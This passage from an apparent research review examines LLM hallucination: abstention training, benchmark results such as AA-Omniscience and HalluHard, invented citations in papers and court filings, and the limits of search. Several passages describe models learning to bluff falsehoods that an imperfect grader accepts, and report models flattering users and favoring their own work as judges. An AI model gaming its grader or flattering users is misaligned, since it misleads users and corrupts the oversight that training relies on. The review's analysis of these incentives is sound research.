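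On obscure facts, the same training seems to have made a 30-billion-parameter model more cautious without making it much better at identifying which of its answers were wrong. The researchers tested it on SimpleQA-Verified and measured how far the accuracy of its answers fell below each target. The average shortfall was 0.368, almost the same as the 0.372 after ordinary training. The model answered fewer questions, which improved its average score from −0.309 to −0.132, still below the zero it would have scored by declining them all.

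This was the largest model that any of these groups trained to state its confidence or follow a target. Larger models may estimate their own reliability more accurately before such training, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

### Signals that don't carry over

If hallucination looked the same inside a model whatever the subject, a detector trained on one subject should work on others. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tests this on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in certain layers could predict when a model was about to hallucinate. Vaddi and Vaddi trained a detector on the activity of such neurons in each of six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral reasoning and code. Given a right answer and a wrong one, a detector rated the wrong one as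 more suspect 78.3% of the time in the domain it was trained on, but only 56.3% of the time in the others.

They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. But the tasks also differed in form. One was to classify the sentiment of financial news, and another was to find vulnerabilities in code. Each detector was also trained on only about 1,000 questions, with more than 300,000 neuron measurements per question, so it could easily have picked up patterns specific to one task. The result is a good reason to test a detector in a new domain before using it there, but it doesn't rule out a common signal that these detectors missed.

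Altinisik and colleagues found a different limit when they trained one model on another's examples of checking and abstaining. Qwen2.5-7B correctly abstained on 21.7% of TriviaQA questions when it learned from its own examples, but on only 0.3% when it learned from Gemma-2-9B's. With examples from a smaller Qwen model, the figure was 17.8%. The researchers suggest that each family of models represents uncertainty in its own way, but they didn't test this explanation.

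Neither result directly tests whether restraint learned in one subject carries over to another. Vaddi and Vaddi didn't train their models to abstain, and the experiment with borrowed examples moved training data between models. Altinisik and colleagues tested trained models on new sets of questions and found that restraint carried over.

### Checking more kinds of answer

Developers can also try to use the answers they can check to train a model's confidence in claims they can't. Wu and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution, although they could check only the final answer. They treated the lowest confidence of any step as the model's confidence in the whole solution, and rewarded the model with the same formula. The model could therefore reduce its penalty for a wrong final answer by assigning low confidence to the weakest step. In tests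 where GPT-5 judged each step, the model rated a right step above a wrong one 79% of the time, up from 62%.

Another approach is to check an answer against retrieved sources. In training, *EchoSpec* gave a right answer the full point only if the agent had retrieved the supporting passage, and less if it hadn't. This discourages lucky guesses, but the developer still needs to know the right answer and which passage supports it.

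For open-ended work, the grader is often another language model. *Abstain-R1*, for example, used one during training to judge the model's explanations of what an unanswerable question was missing. A written rubric can make such grading more consistent by dividing one broad judgement into several narrow ones. But the model being trained is not penalized for a false claim that none of the criteria cover, and the grader can misjudge the claims they do cover.

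Even a fairly good grader can make guessing worthwhile. Suppose a model earns 1 point for an accepted answer, loses 1 for a rejected one and gets nothing for abstaining. With a perfect grader, it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the grader instead accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of plausible wrong ones, an answer with probability p of being right has a 0.95p + 0.3(1 − p) chance of acceptance, which exceeds 50% once p is above about 31%. If the model learns to write falsehoods that the grader accepts half the time, it gains on average from any answer with some chance of being right. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this incentive to bluff.

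Rewarding a model for stating its confidence honestly doesn't solve this, because the model learns to predict whether the grader will accept an answer. With the same grader, an answer that is 30% likely to be right has about a 50% chance of being accepted, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 50% confidence. Tan and colleagues also warn that grading errors may affect the confidence a model learns to state.

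A program can make the same mistake if it gives credit for partly correct answers. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to disprove false mathematical conjectures. For example, 9 disproves "every odd number above 1 is prime". The number 7 meets the conditions of being odd and above 1, but it fails as a counterexample because it is prime. One version of the reward gave partial credit for meeting such conditions, so a failed counterexample could earn up to 0.35, while an abstention lost 0.20. Models trained with partial credit abstained on 2% of the test problems, compared with 10% for models trained without it.

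People are imperfect graders too, and reinforcement learning can leave behind the errors they find hardest to spot. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Volunteers had up to 20 seconds to check each claim against a picture. Most people notice that a cloudy sky isn't "clear and cloudless", but it is harder to tell whether a boat is "wooden". The researchers then trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B with an ordinary reward for correctness. Its error rate fell from 47% to 19% on questions whose falsehoods were easy to spot, but only from 67% to 43% where they were hard to spot.

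When the researchers increased the penalty for errors on questions the volunteers had found difficult, the error rate on the hard-to-spot group fell further, to 35%, and overall accuracy rose slightly. Two other models also made fewer hard-to-spot errors than with the ordinary reward. But the training compared every response with a reference answer, so this method can't supply a reward for questions where the developer has no such answer.

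## Do hallucination rates fall as models become more capable?

Training models to show restraint in every subject would matter less if they could correctly answer nearly every question they were asked. People who expect hallucination to fade as models improve rely on this argument, which doesn't require models to become less prone to guessing. Even a model that never abstains will name the capital of France correctly, because it has learned the answer. If models learned law and medicine as well as they have learned capital cities, their tendency to guess would do little harm in those subjects either. Better reasoning would similarly help by preventing misapplied facts like those Hu and colleagues found.

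To test this, it helps to split the overall error rate into two factors:

overall error rate = (100% − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate.

A model's overall error rate is the product of two factors. The first is the share of questions the model doesn't get right, which shrinks as the model learns more. The second is the share of those questions that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining or answering in part. This second share depends on how readily the model guesses and how well it detects gaps in its knowledge. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and answers half of the rest wrongly. Its overall error rate is 40% × 50% = 20%. If it learns enough to get 90% right and still answers half of the rest wrongly, its error rate falls to 10% × 50% = 5%.

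The two factors aren't completely independent. When a model starts withholding doubtful answers, the second factor falls, but the first rises because some of the withheld answers would have been right.

Error rates can also fall without any gain in knowledge. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA without telling the models how answers would be scored. GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers despite its lower accuracy, because its conditional rate was about 25%, compared with 97% for o4-mini. A falling error rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the optimists are right about the cause.

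### A test of obscure professional facts

*AA-Omniscience* has measured both factors since November 2025. Jackson and colleagues chose 42 topics from business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the unsuitable ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" had many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

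The models answer from memory, without searching the web. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, compares each response with the reference answer. Each model takes the test only once, but when the researchers ran it ten times on a sample of models, the scores hardly varied.

The test's design could affect the trend. The researchers tried candidate questions on models from several developers and used the results to keep the test difficult, which probably makes later models look slightly better than they are. If a question is on the test partly because the models of 2025 got it wrong, a new model that makes different mistakes is more likely to get it right, even if it has no more knowledge overall. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 might favor models from the same family, and that all the questions are in English.

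### From barely above zero to 67

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Jackson and colleagues wrote in their announcement that all the others were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The highest score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. By April 2026 the highest was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, followed by 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 for GPT-5.5.

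Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 in October. It removed the questions it had published and those that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, revised faulty questions, and added new ones. Gemini 4 Carbon soon led the new version with a net score of 54, and Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67.

The table shows both factors for some of these models. Where a source gives only two of the measures, the others follow from the formulas. The published figures are rounded, so the derived ones may be off by about a point.

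| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Conditional rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 26% | 22 | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 48% | 31 | 5 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | Original | 39% | 81% | 49 | −10 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | Original | 57% | 86% | 37 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high reasoning | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2 | 46 |
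| Gemini 4 Carbon, high reasoning | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 4.5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum reasoning | 1.1 | 65% | 50% | 17 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum reasoning | 1.1 | 79% | 57% | 12 | 67 |

Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on version 1.1 because the questions changed. The rise in the best net score from 33 to 67 therefore can't be due to an easier test, and probably understates the improvement.

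Removing easy questions affects some measures more than others. Model A, the invented model from earlier, got 80 of 100 questions right, got 15 wrong and abstained on five. If the test dropped 40 of the questions the model got right, its accuracy would fall from 80% to 67%, its overall error rate would rise from 15% to 25%, and its net score would fall from 65 to 42. Its conditional rate would remain 75%, because that rate ignores the questions a model gets right. Conditional rates are therefore safer to compare between versions of the test than the other measures, although the new and revised questions may still have changed conditional rates somewhat.

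Memorization of the 600 questions that Jackson and colleagues published doesn't explain the rising scores. If developers had trained their models on those questions, the models should have scored higher on them than on the private ones. But when Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on both sets in October, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the published questions.

### Which factor has moved

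OpenAI's models provide the best support for the optimistic view. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, both tested on the original version, the share of questions not answered correctly fell from 61% to 43%. The conditional rate, which is the share of those questions that got a wrong answer, rose from 81% to 86%. Wrong answers still fell from 49 to 37 per 100 questions, though they would have fallen to 35 if the conditional rate had stayed at 81%.

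Two of Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a conditional rate of 50%, which implies an accuracy of about 65%. Fable 5.2 has a higher conditional rate, 57%, but it answers so many more questions correctly that it gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 17 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's models have improved on this test mainly by answering more questions correctly. Their conditional rate has risen slightly since November 2025, when it was 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

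At the test's launch, Jackson and colleagues reported that the conditional rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which puts it near 80% or above. Gemini 4 Argon's is 4%. A change of questions could hardly account for a fall that large. Argon answers fewer than half of the questions correctly, but it gives wrong answers to only about two in 100. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains on the general Intelligence Index to fewer hallucinations and better performance as an agent.

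Carbon, which followed a month later, gets ten more questions right per 100 than Argon but gives more than twice as many wrong answers. The more capable model hallucinated more often because the rise in its conditional rate outweighed its gain in accuracy. The overall error rate is still low, but the comparison shows that greater knowledge doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

GPT-6 Astra also seems to have improved on OpenAI's earlier models, with a conditional rate of 50% on version 1.1, but that is still far higher than the rate for either of Google's new models. The leading developers are therefore making different choices about when a model should answer, even as all their models become more knowledgeable.

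In each of the three same-version comparisons (GPT-5 with GPT-5.5, Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2, and Argon with Carbon), the more accurate model also had the higher conditional rate. Three pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a greater tendency to answer could explain part of the pattern. A model that attempts more doubtful questions gets some right, which raises its accuracy, and others wrong, which can raise its conditional rate. Claude Mythos 5.1 differed from Mythos 5 in the same way. Some of the apparent gain in knowledge may therefore come from attempting questions that an earlier model would have declined.

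The reasoning setting can also change the conditional rate, even though the model's stored knowledge is the same. Carbon has the lowest rate on the current leaderboard, 4%, at medium reasoning, but its rate at high reasoning is 11%. Longer reasoning may lead the model to find an answer it treats as good enough to give, which fits the earlier evidence that reasoning can reduce abstention. But comparing two settings of one model isn't enough to establish that reasoning has this effect in general.

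### What each route costs

Fable 5.2 gives about 21 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon at high reasoning, and about 7.5 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable's extra answers are probably worth having for a reader who wants leads to check, but someone who will act on an answer without checking it may prefer Carbon.

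Carbon's answers are also more accurate. Excluding abstentions and partly correct answers, about 93% are right, compared with 87% of Fable's. Argon reaches about 96%, but it answers only about half the questions. These figures don't show that Google's models are better at identifying which questions they can answer correctly, because those models also answer fewer questions, and the leaderboard doesn't compare models at equal answer rates.

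If Fable kept its 79% accuracy and cut its conditional rate to Argon's 4%, it would give fewer than one wrong answer per 100 questions. No model in the table comes close to combining such high accuracy with such a low conditional rate. Judging by the earlier experiments on abstention, Fable would lose some right answers if its developers simply made it more cautious.

Achieving the same result through more knowledge alone would take a large increase in accuracy. To bring its overall error rate down to 1%, a model with a conditional rate of 57% needs an accuracy of 98.2%, and one with GPT-5.5's rate of 86% needs 98.8%. With a rate of 4%, 75% is enough. The optimists are right that errors disappear as accuracy approaches 100%, even if the model always guesses. But on difficult questions, today's best models are still far enough from 100% that how often they guess matters a great deal.

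### Larger models know more but don't always guess less

Developers have often made models more capable by making them larger. Jackson and colleagues compared size with performance among models whose weights anyone can download. Larger models were clearly more accurate but didn't consistently have lower conditional rates. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its conditional rate was only 51%. The much smaller Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also beat models of similar or greater size on net score.

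This makes sense if size mostly affects the first factor. A larger model can store more facts, but what it does when it lacks one depends on its training. Size alone is still a poor guide to the second factor. LFM3-1.7B, which has fewer than 2 billion parameters, has the third-lowest conditional rate on Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, at 8%. Like the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B, it must be declining most of the questions. Argon has a similarly low conditional rate but also answers 48% of the questions correctly, which makes it much more useful.

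General ability did not reliably predict performance on *AA-Omniscience* either. At launch, MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on the Intelligence Index but poorly on *AA-Omniscience*, while Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. A model can become better at coding or mathematics without learning more law. The argument that capability reduces hallucination can therefore apply only to capability in the subject the user is asking about.

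The models' knowledge also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. A model's average hallucination rate across domains can fall while the model remains unreliable in the domain a user needs.

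A low conditional rate on this test doesn't refute the view that models stay overconfident where their answers can't be checked. The test covers several subjects outside mathematics and code, but a grader can check every answer against a short reference answer, and developers could train on similar questions. The test also includes an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Argon's low rate under those conditions is impressive, but it doesn't show how Argon behaves when a user asks for a legal strategy and says nothing about uncertainty.

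### Invented references have nearly disappeared

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still held. Many of the findings were about weaknesses, including several kinds of hallucination. They repeated the original setups on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend for each finding. They classed a finding as expired if its trend had fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect by the end of September 2026.

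By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. The expired ones included letter counting and invented references, both common examples in debates about hallucination. Walters and Wilder (2023) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on their study, Turner (2026) describes the rate for the leading models as at or approaching zero, though he considers anything above zero too high.

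A finding can be classed as "expired" while some models still show a strong effect, because the classification depends on a trend across models. The one-fifth limit is also fairly lenient. A finding that 55% of references were invented would expire once the trend reached 11%. The newest models invent a much smaller share than that, so the conclusion about invented references doesn't depend on the choice of limit.

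This is a large improvement on a task people use chatbots for. It supports the optimistic view of hallucination as a whole, but its cause is unclear. Newer models may have memorized more titles, or they may leave out uncertain ones. Developers may also have worked especially hard on invented references because they were notorious. If so, the fall in these errors would overstate the improvement in less well-known kinds.

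Two other kinds of hallucination in the study had declined but not disappeared. Models still invent the names of software packages and make things up about niche subjects. The theory of rare facts would predict the second result, but the published findings don't include the separate accuracy and abstention rates needed to test that explanation.

None of the three findings that had grown stronger was a hallucination. Models favored their own work more when acting as judges, matched their praise more closely to the user's preferences, and chose random numbers less evenly. The first two still matter for the argument about checking, because developers often use models to grade work that a program can't check. A judge that favors its own writing or tells users what they want to hear could reward false claims during training, even as models become better at recalling facts.

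Published research can make models look worse than they are now. *The shelf life of LLM findings* reports that within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had substantially weakened. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,864 studies comparing language models and finds that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the evaluations tested models at least a year old. Turner cites an April 2026 paper that compared doctoral students with generative AI but used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A hallucination rate in a new paper may therefore describe a model that most users have stopped using.

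### Harder questions

Users may not see fewer errors when a model's error rate on a fixed set of questions falls, because they may ask harder questions as models improve. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, and one question in ten is hard. Users get a wrong answer 2.9% of the time. A better model halves both error rates, so users trust it with more difficult work and half their questions are hard. They now get a wrong answer 5.25% of the time.

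Benchmark designers do something similar deliberately. For example, Artificial Analysis replaced questions that models had mastered, and most models' scores fell. Measuring how much users do the same would require a record of their questions over several years.

This objection explains why people might notice no improvement, and why a company can't use a benchmark result to predict how many false statements its customers will receive. It doesn't refute the claim that capability reduces hallucination, since a fair comparison gives each model the same questions. Users may also be better off with a higher error rate if the model helps with work that no earlier model could do.

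### Rare errors can escape notice

People may also check less carefully as errors become rarer, so a more accurate model could mislead them more often. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of its answers and users catch 90% of the errors. Then 1% of its answers mislead them. If a better model is wrong in only 2% of its answers but users catch only 25% of the errors, 1.5% of its answers mislead them.

The spread of invented references in scientific papers shows how easily people can miss such errors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It conservatively estimates that 146,932 references invented by language models appeared in 2025, and finds that preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The invented references were spread thinly across many papers, but especially common in fields that had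 adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career researchers. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that some invented citations also survived peer review at leading conferences.

Fabricated references are hard to find because they are a tiny share of the total. Aaron Tay, a data librarian at Singapore Management University, describes an audit in which Topaz and colleagues tried to verify 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and identified 4,046 fabricated ones, or about one in 24,000. If the fabricated references were spread evenly and each paper had 50 references, a reviewer would have to check every reference in about 480 papers to find one.

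The rise in 2025 doesn't contradict Queen and Zou's finding that the newest models rarely invent references. The papers came from people using earlier models, and more people were using AI to write them. The total number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls, if use grows fast enough. If a model makes one tenth as many errors per answer but people ask for 20 times as many answers, the total doubles.

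These audits suggest that existing checks let many false references through, so checking is still necessary, although a lower hallucination rate is useful. However, the audits don't show that authors or reviewers became less careful because the models had improved, since they may never have checked references thoroughly.

### Questions nobody can answer

More knowledge helps least with questions that have no knowable answer, such as what a stranger had for lunch on a day nobody recorded. Accuracy on those questions is always zero, so the overall error rate on them equals the conditional rate. If such questions make up 5% of what people ask, a model that gets everything else right but answers 57% of them would have an error rate of about 2.9% across all questions. If it answered only 4% of them, that rate would be 0.2%.

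*AA-Omniscience* can't measure this part of the problem because Jackson and colleagues removed ambiguous questions, such as how much the Bingham Canyon mine would produce in a year at full capacity if copper cost 70 cents a pound. Removing them made sense for a test in which every question needs one right answer, but users ask such questions too, and a model's conditional rate may be quite different on them. In the test on Arctic science, even models that often abstained did so only slightly more when the right answer was missing from the choices.

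Greater capability can still help with some unanswerable questions. A model that has learned every treaty two countries have signed can recognize that a question about another treaty between them rests on a mistake. Better reasoning can help a model detect that a mathematics problem lacks a necessary fact, although Gu and colleagues found that models often detect this and answer anyway. A model can't learn or work out what a stranger ate for lunch, so it can avoid a false answer only by identifying the question as unanswerable and declining to guess.

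## Do search and tools remove the problem?

Search can't find facts that nobody recorded, but most of the rare facts people ask about are written down somewhere. A model with a search engine can give a stranger's birthday by finding the right page, reading it correctly and reporting the date faithfully, even if it didn't memorize the date from a single mention in its training text. The singleton bound applies to facts a model has to recall, so it sets no minimum error rate for a system that can look them up.

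Search greatly improves accuracy on short questions. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 answered about 49% of SimpleQA's questions correctly from memory and 44% wrongly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.1% accuracy for the reasoning version of GPT-5 with web search, on a benchmark where about 3% of the questions are faulty. The two setups differ, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. Unlike abstaining, which can only remove wrong answers, search also replaces many of them with right ones.

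But unlike the oracle in the impossibility proofs, a search engine can return a false page, and the model can misuse a true one.

### From the question to the cited answer

To give a good cited answer, a model must search when it needs to, find a sound source, read it correctly and report what it contains. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only about 81% of the time. A model that detects a failed step can search again or abstain, so the real figure may be better.

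The decision to search depends on the model's confidence. If an error loses L points, raising the chance of a right answer from p₀ to p₁ raises the expected score for answering by

(p₁ − p₀)(1 + L).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and a search makes the answer 97% likely to be right but takes time and money worth 0.1 points. If a model's answer from memory is 60% likely to be right, searching first would raise its expected score by 0.37 × 4 = 1.48 points, before subtracting the 0.1. But if the model overestimates that likelihood as 96%, the estimated gain is only 0.04 points, which is less than 0.1, so it doesn't search. Developers can avoid this mistake by making the model search every time, but they then spend time and money on many unnecessary searches.

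Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, without follow-ups, about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model has usually seen no trace of an invented paper but a few traces of an obscure one, and that those few traces put it in a "dangerous middle zone" where a guess might be right. This may also make it harder for a model to decide when to search, though the experiment didn't measure that decision. If the same traces make a model less likely to search, it will skip searches for facts that it remembers poorly but could easily look up.

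A model that does search may find a poor source. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes two audits of Perplexity, a service that answers questions from web searches. Haus Research checked 1,826 citations behind claims about 210 technology companies, and 34.7% led to pages that wouldn't open or contained none of the figures cited. Citations about who runs a company did worst, with 44.3% passing, which may be partly because such facts change often and pages become outdated. Trellner Research found that three linked websites had published 215,128 machine-made "best software" pages aimed at AI services, and had become the third-largest source of evidence for Perplexity's product recommendations. The AI Downside exists to document AI's failings, so it is more likely to report audits that went badly.

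Even a good source doesn't guarantee a faithful report. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", citing the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The citation correctly identifies a real paper, but according to that paper, the reference answers should not change over time, so a reader who only checked that the paper existed would miss the error.

### The same models with and without search

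*HalluHard* tests for this kind of error in longer conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. In one legal question, a mechanic on trial for assault had told a witness the night before the alleged crime that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to say whether the court can admit the witness's testimony about this. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

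Outside coding, an automated judge samples five claims from each answer, searches for the cited sources and reads the full text, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist, if the citation is wrong or if the source doesn't support the claim. In coding, the whole answer fails if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, such as the plausible-sounding function "read_jsonl" in the Python library pandas. On a sample of more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about whether the source was real and 88% of the time about whether it supported the claim.

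A true claim can fail if the model cites the wrong page for it. The rates below therefore measure unsupported claims and aren't comparable with the error rates on SimpleQA or *AA-Omniscience*.

| Share that failed | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
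| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding (whole answers) | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average failure rate but cut GPT's by less than a third. In two of the eight comparisons, GPT on law and Claude on coding, the failure rate was slightly higher with search, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

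For research papers, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting those cases from the total leaves the claims whose source was real and correctly cited but didn't support them.

| Research papers | Source missing or wrongly cited | Source real, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
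| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. But GPT attached unsupported claims to real papers almost as often as before, while Claude did so half as often. This may be partly because Claude cited far more encyclopedia pages, whereas GPT more often chose research papers. Many of those papers were PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so they cited them without being able to check the details. Developers can fix this fault in the tool without improving the model.

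Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later answers, because the model's input includes its earlier answers along with the new question. A search in the third turn may therefore come too late if the model already treats an invented source as real.

Newer models do better even without search. The average failure rate fell from 64.8% for GPT-5 Thinking to 53.8% for its successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking. Fan and colleagues tested only models older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so their figures probably overstate how often today's best models make unsupported claims.

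For code, running the program is a better check than searching the web. If a program calls a function that doesn't exist, it stops with an error message when it reaches that line, and the model can fix the call before the user sees the answer. A calculator similarly lets the model correct arithmetic. These tools prevent a narrower range of errors than search, but they don't depend on what someone else has written.

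### Invented cases in court

People have submitted court filings without checking the citations a model gave them. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since collected similar decisions from dozens of countries, most of them involving people who represented themselves.

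*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported on November 23, 2026, that Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases. The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, with 117 in the fourth quarter by the time of the report. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

He may be right, but the count also depends on how many people use AI for legal work and how often someone catches the errors. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore omits invented cases that nobody noticed or that a lawyer removed before filing. If more lawyers now check citations against court records, the count will fall even if models invent cases as often as before. Falling use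 is a less likely explanation. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier, although summer associates are hardly typical of people who represent themselves.

The latest quarters may also be incomplete. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin therefore seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then, and he may still add many from 2026.

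The total also doesn't show how common the problem is. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* counts about 955 documented instances among some 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. Clio sells software to lawyers, and its figure mixes cases prepared with and without AI. The audit of 111 million scientific references by Zhao, Yin and colleagues is better evidence of prevalence because they searched for invented references themselves instead of relying on complaints.

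Search hasn't eliminated these errors either. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited a case that didn't exist. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Specialist tools that retrieve legal documents before answering have also hallucinated. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), reported rates of 17% to 33%.

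Some of the errors now involve real sources, as in *HalluHard*. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of the law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who had cited real cases but learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

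A court database can show in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports an argument. The decline in Charlotin's count could therefore partly reflect a shift towards errors that opponents and judges are less likely to notice.

### Questions no source can answer

Search can't supply a fact that nobody wrote down, such as what was said in a conversation without witnesses or notes. It may even make a false answer more likely, because a search for an obscure person often returns pages about someone else with the same name.

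An empty search is stronger evidence in some sources than in others. If a package is missing from a programming language's official index, a model can safely say that users can't install it from there. If a web search finds no record of a stranger's wedding, the wedding may still have happened, so the model should report only that it found nothing.

Models have become fairly good at noticing when a supplied document lacks the answer. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) tested whether they would invent evidence for a figure that a long document didn't contain. In results from August 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%, though Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. The test has just 204 questions, and deciding that one document lacks a figure is easier than deciding that the web does.

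A source can often help when a question has a false premise. If someone asks why Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize for relativity, a model can find that he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect. It still has to correct the question instead of looking for reasons to support the premise. Search can also return pages that share the mistake, especially on disputed news. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that were spreading online in January 2026, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. They included Perplexity, which searches the web, but the figure doesn't show how many errors came from bad sources and how many from bad memory.

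### What search costs

For short questions with a reliable answer on the web, search removes most of the conflict between avoiding errors and giving right answers, because the model can look up the answer instead of guessing or abstaining. The models in *HalluHard* still made many unsupported claims in long answers with citations, and removing those claims brings the conflict back in another form.

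A developer could have a second model check every cited claim and delete those it finds unsupported. This would be cheap compared with human checking. Two postgraduates took about ten hours to check the claims in ten answers about research papers, partly because they had to understand the papers first. The *HalluHard* judge's searches cost about 11 cents for ten answers, plus the cost of running the language model. But the judge and the annotators disagreed about whether roughly one claim in eight was supported. Whenever the judge wrongly rejects a claim, the user loses a true statement, and a stricter judge would reject more true statements. A model that repeats only what its sources state also omits correct conclusions that no source states explicitly.

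Searching and reading take time, which matters little for a legal brief but may be unacceptable in a spoken conversation. Users also come to depend on pages that can disappear, go out of date or exist only to influence AI services. If several assistants rely on the same false page, they will all repeat its mistake, and comparing their answers won't reveal it.
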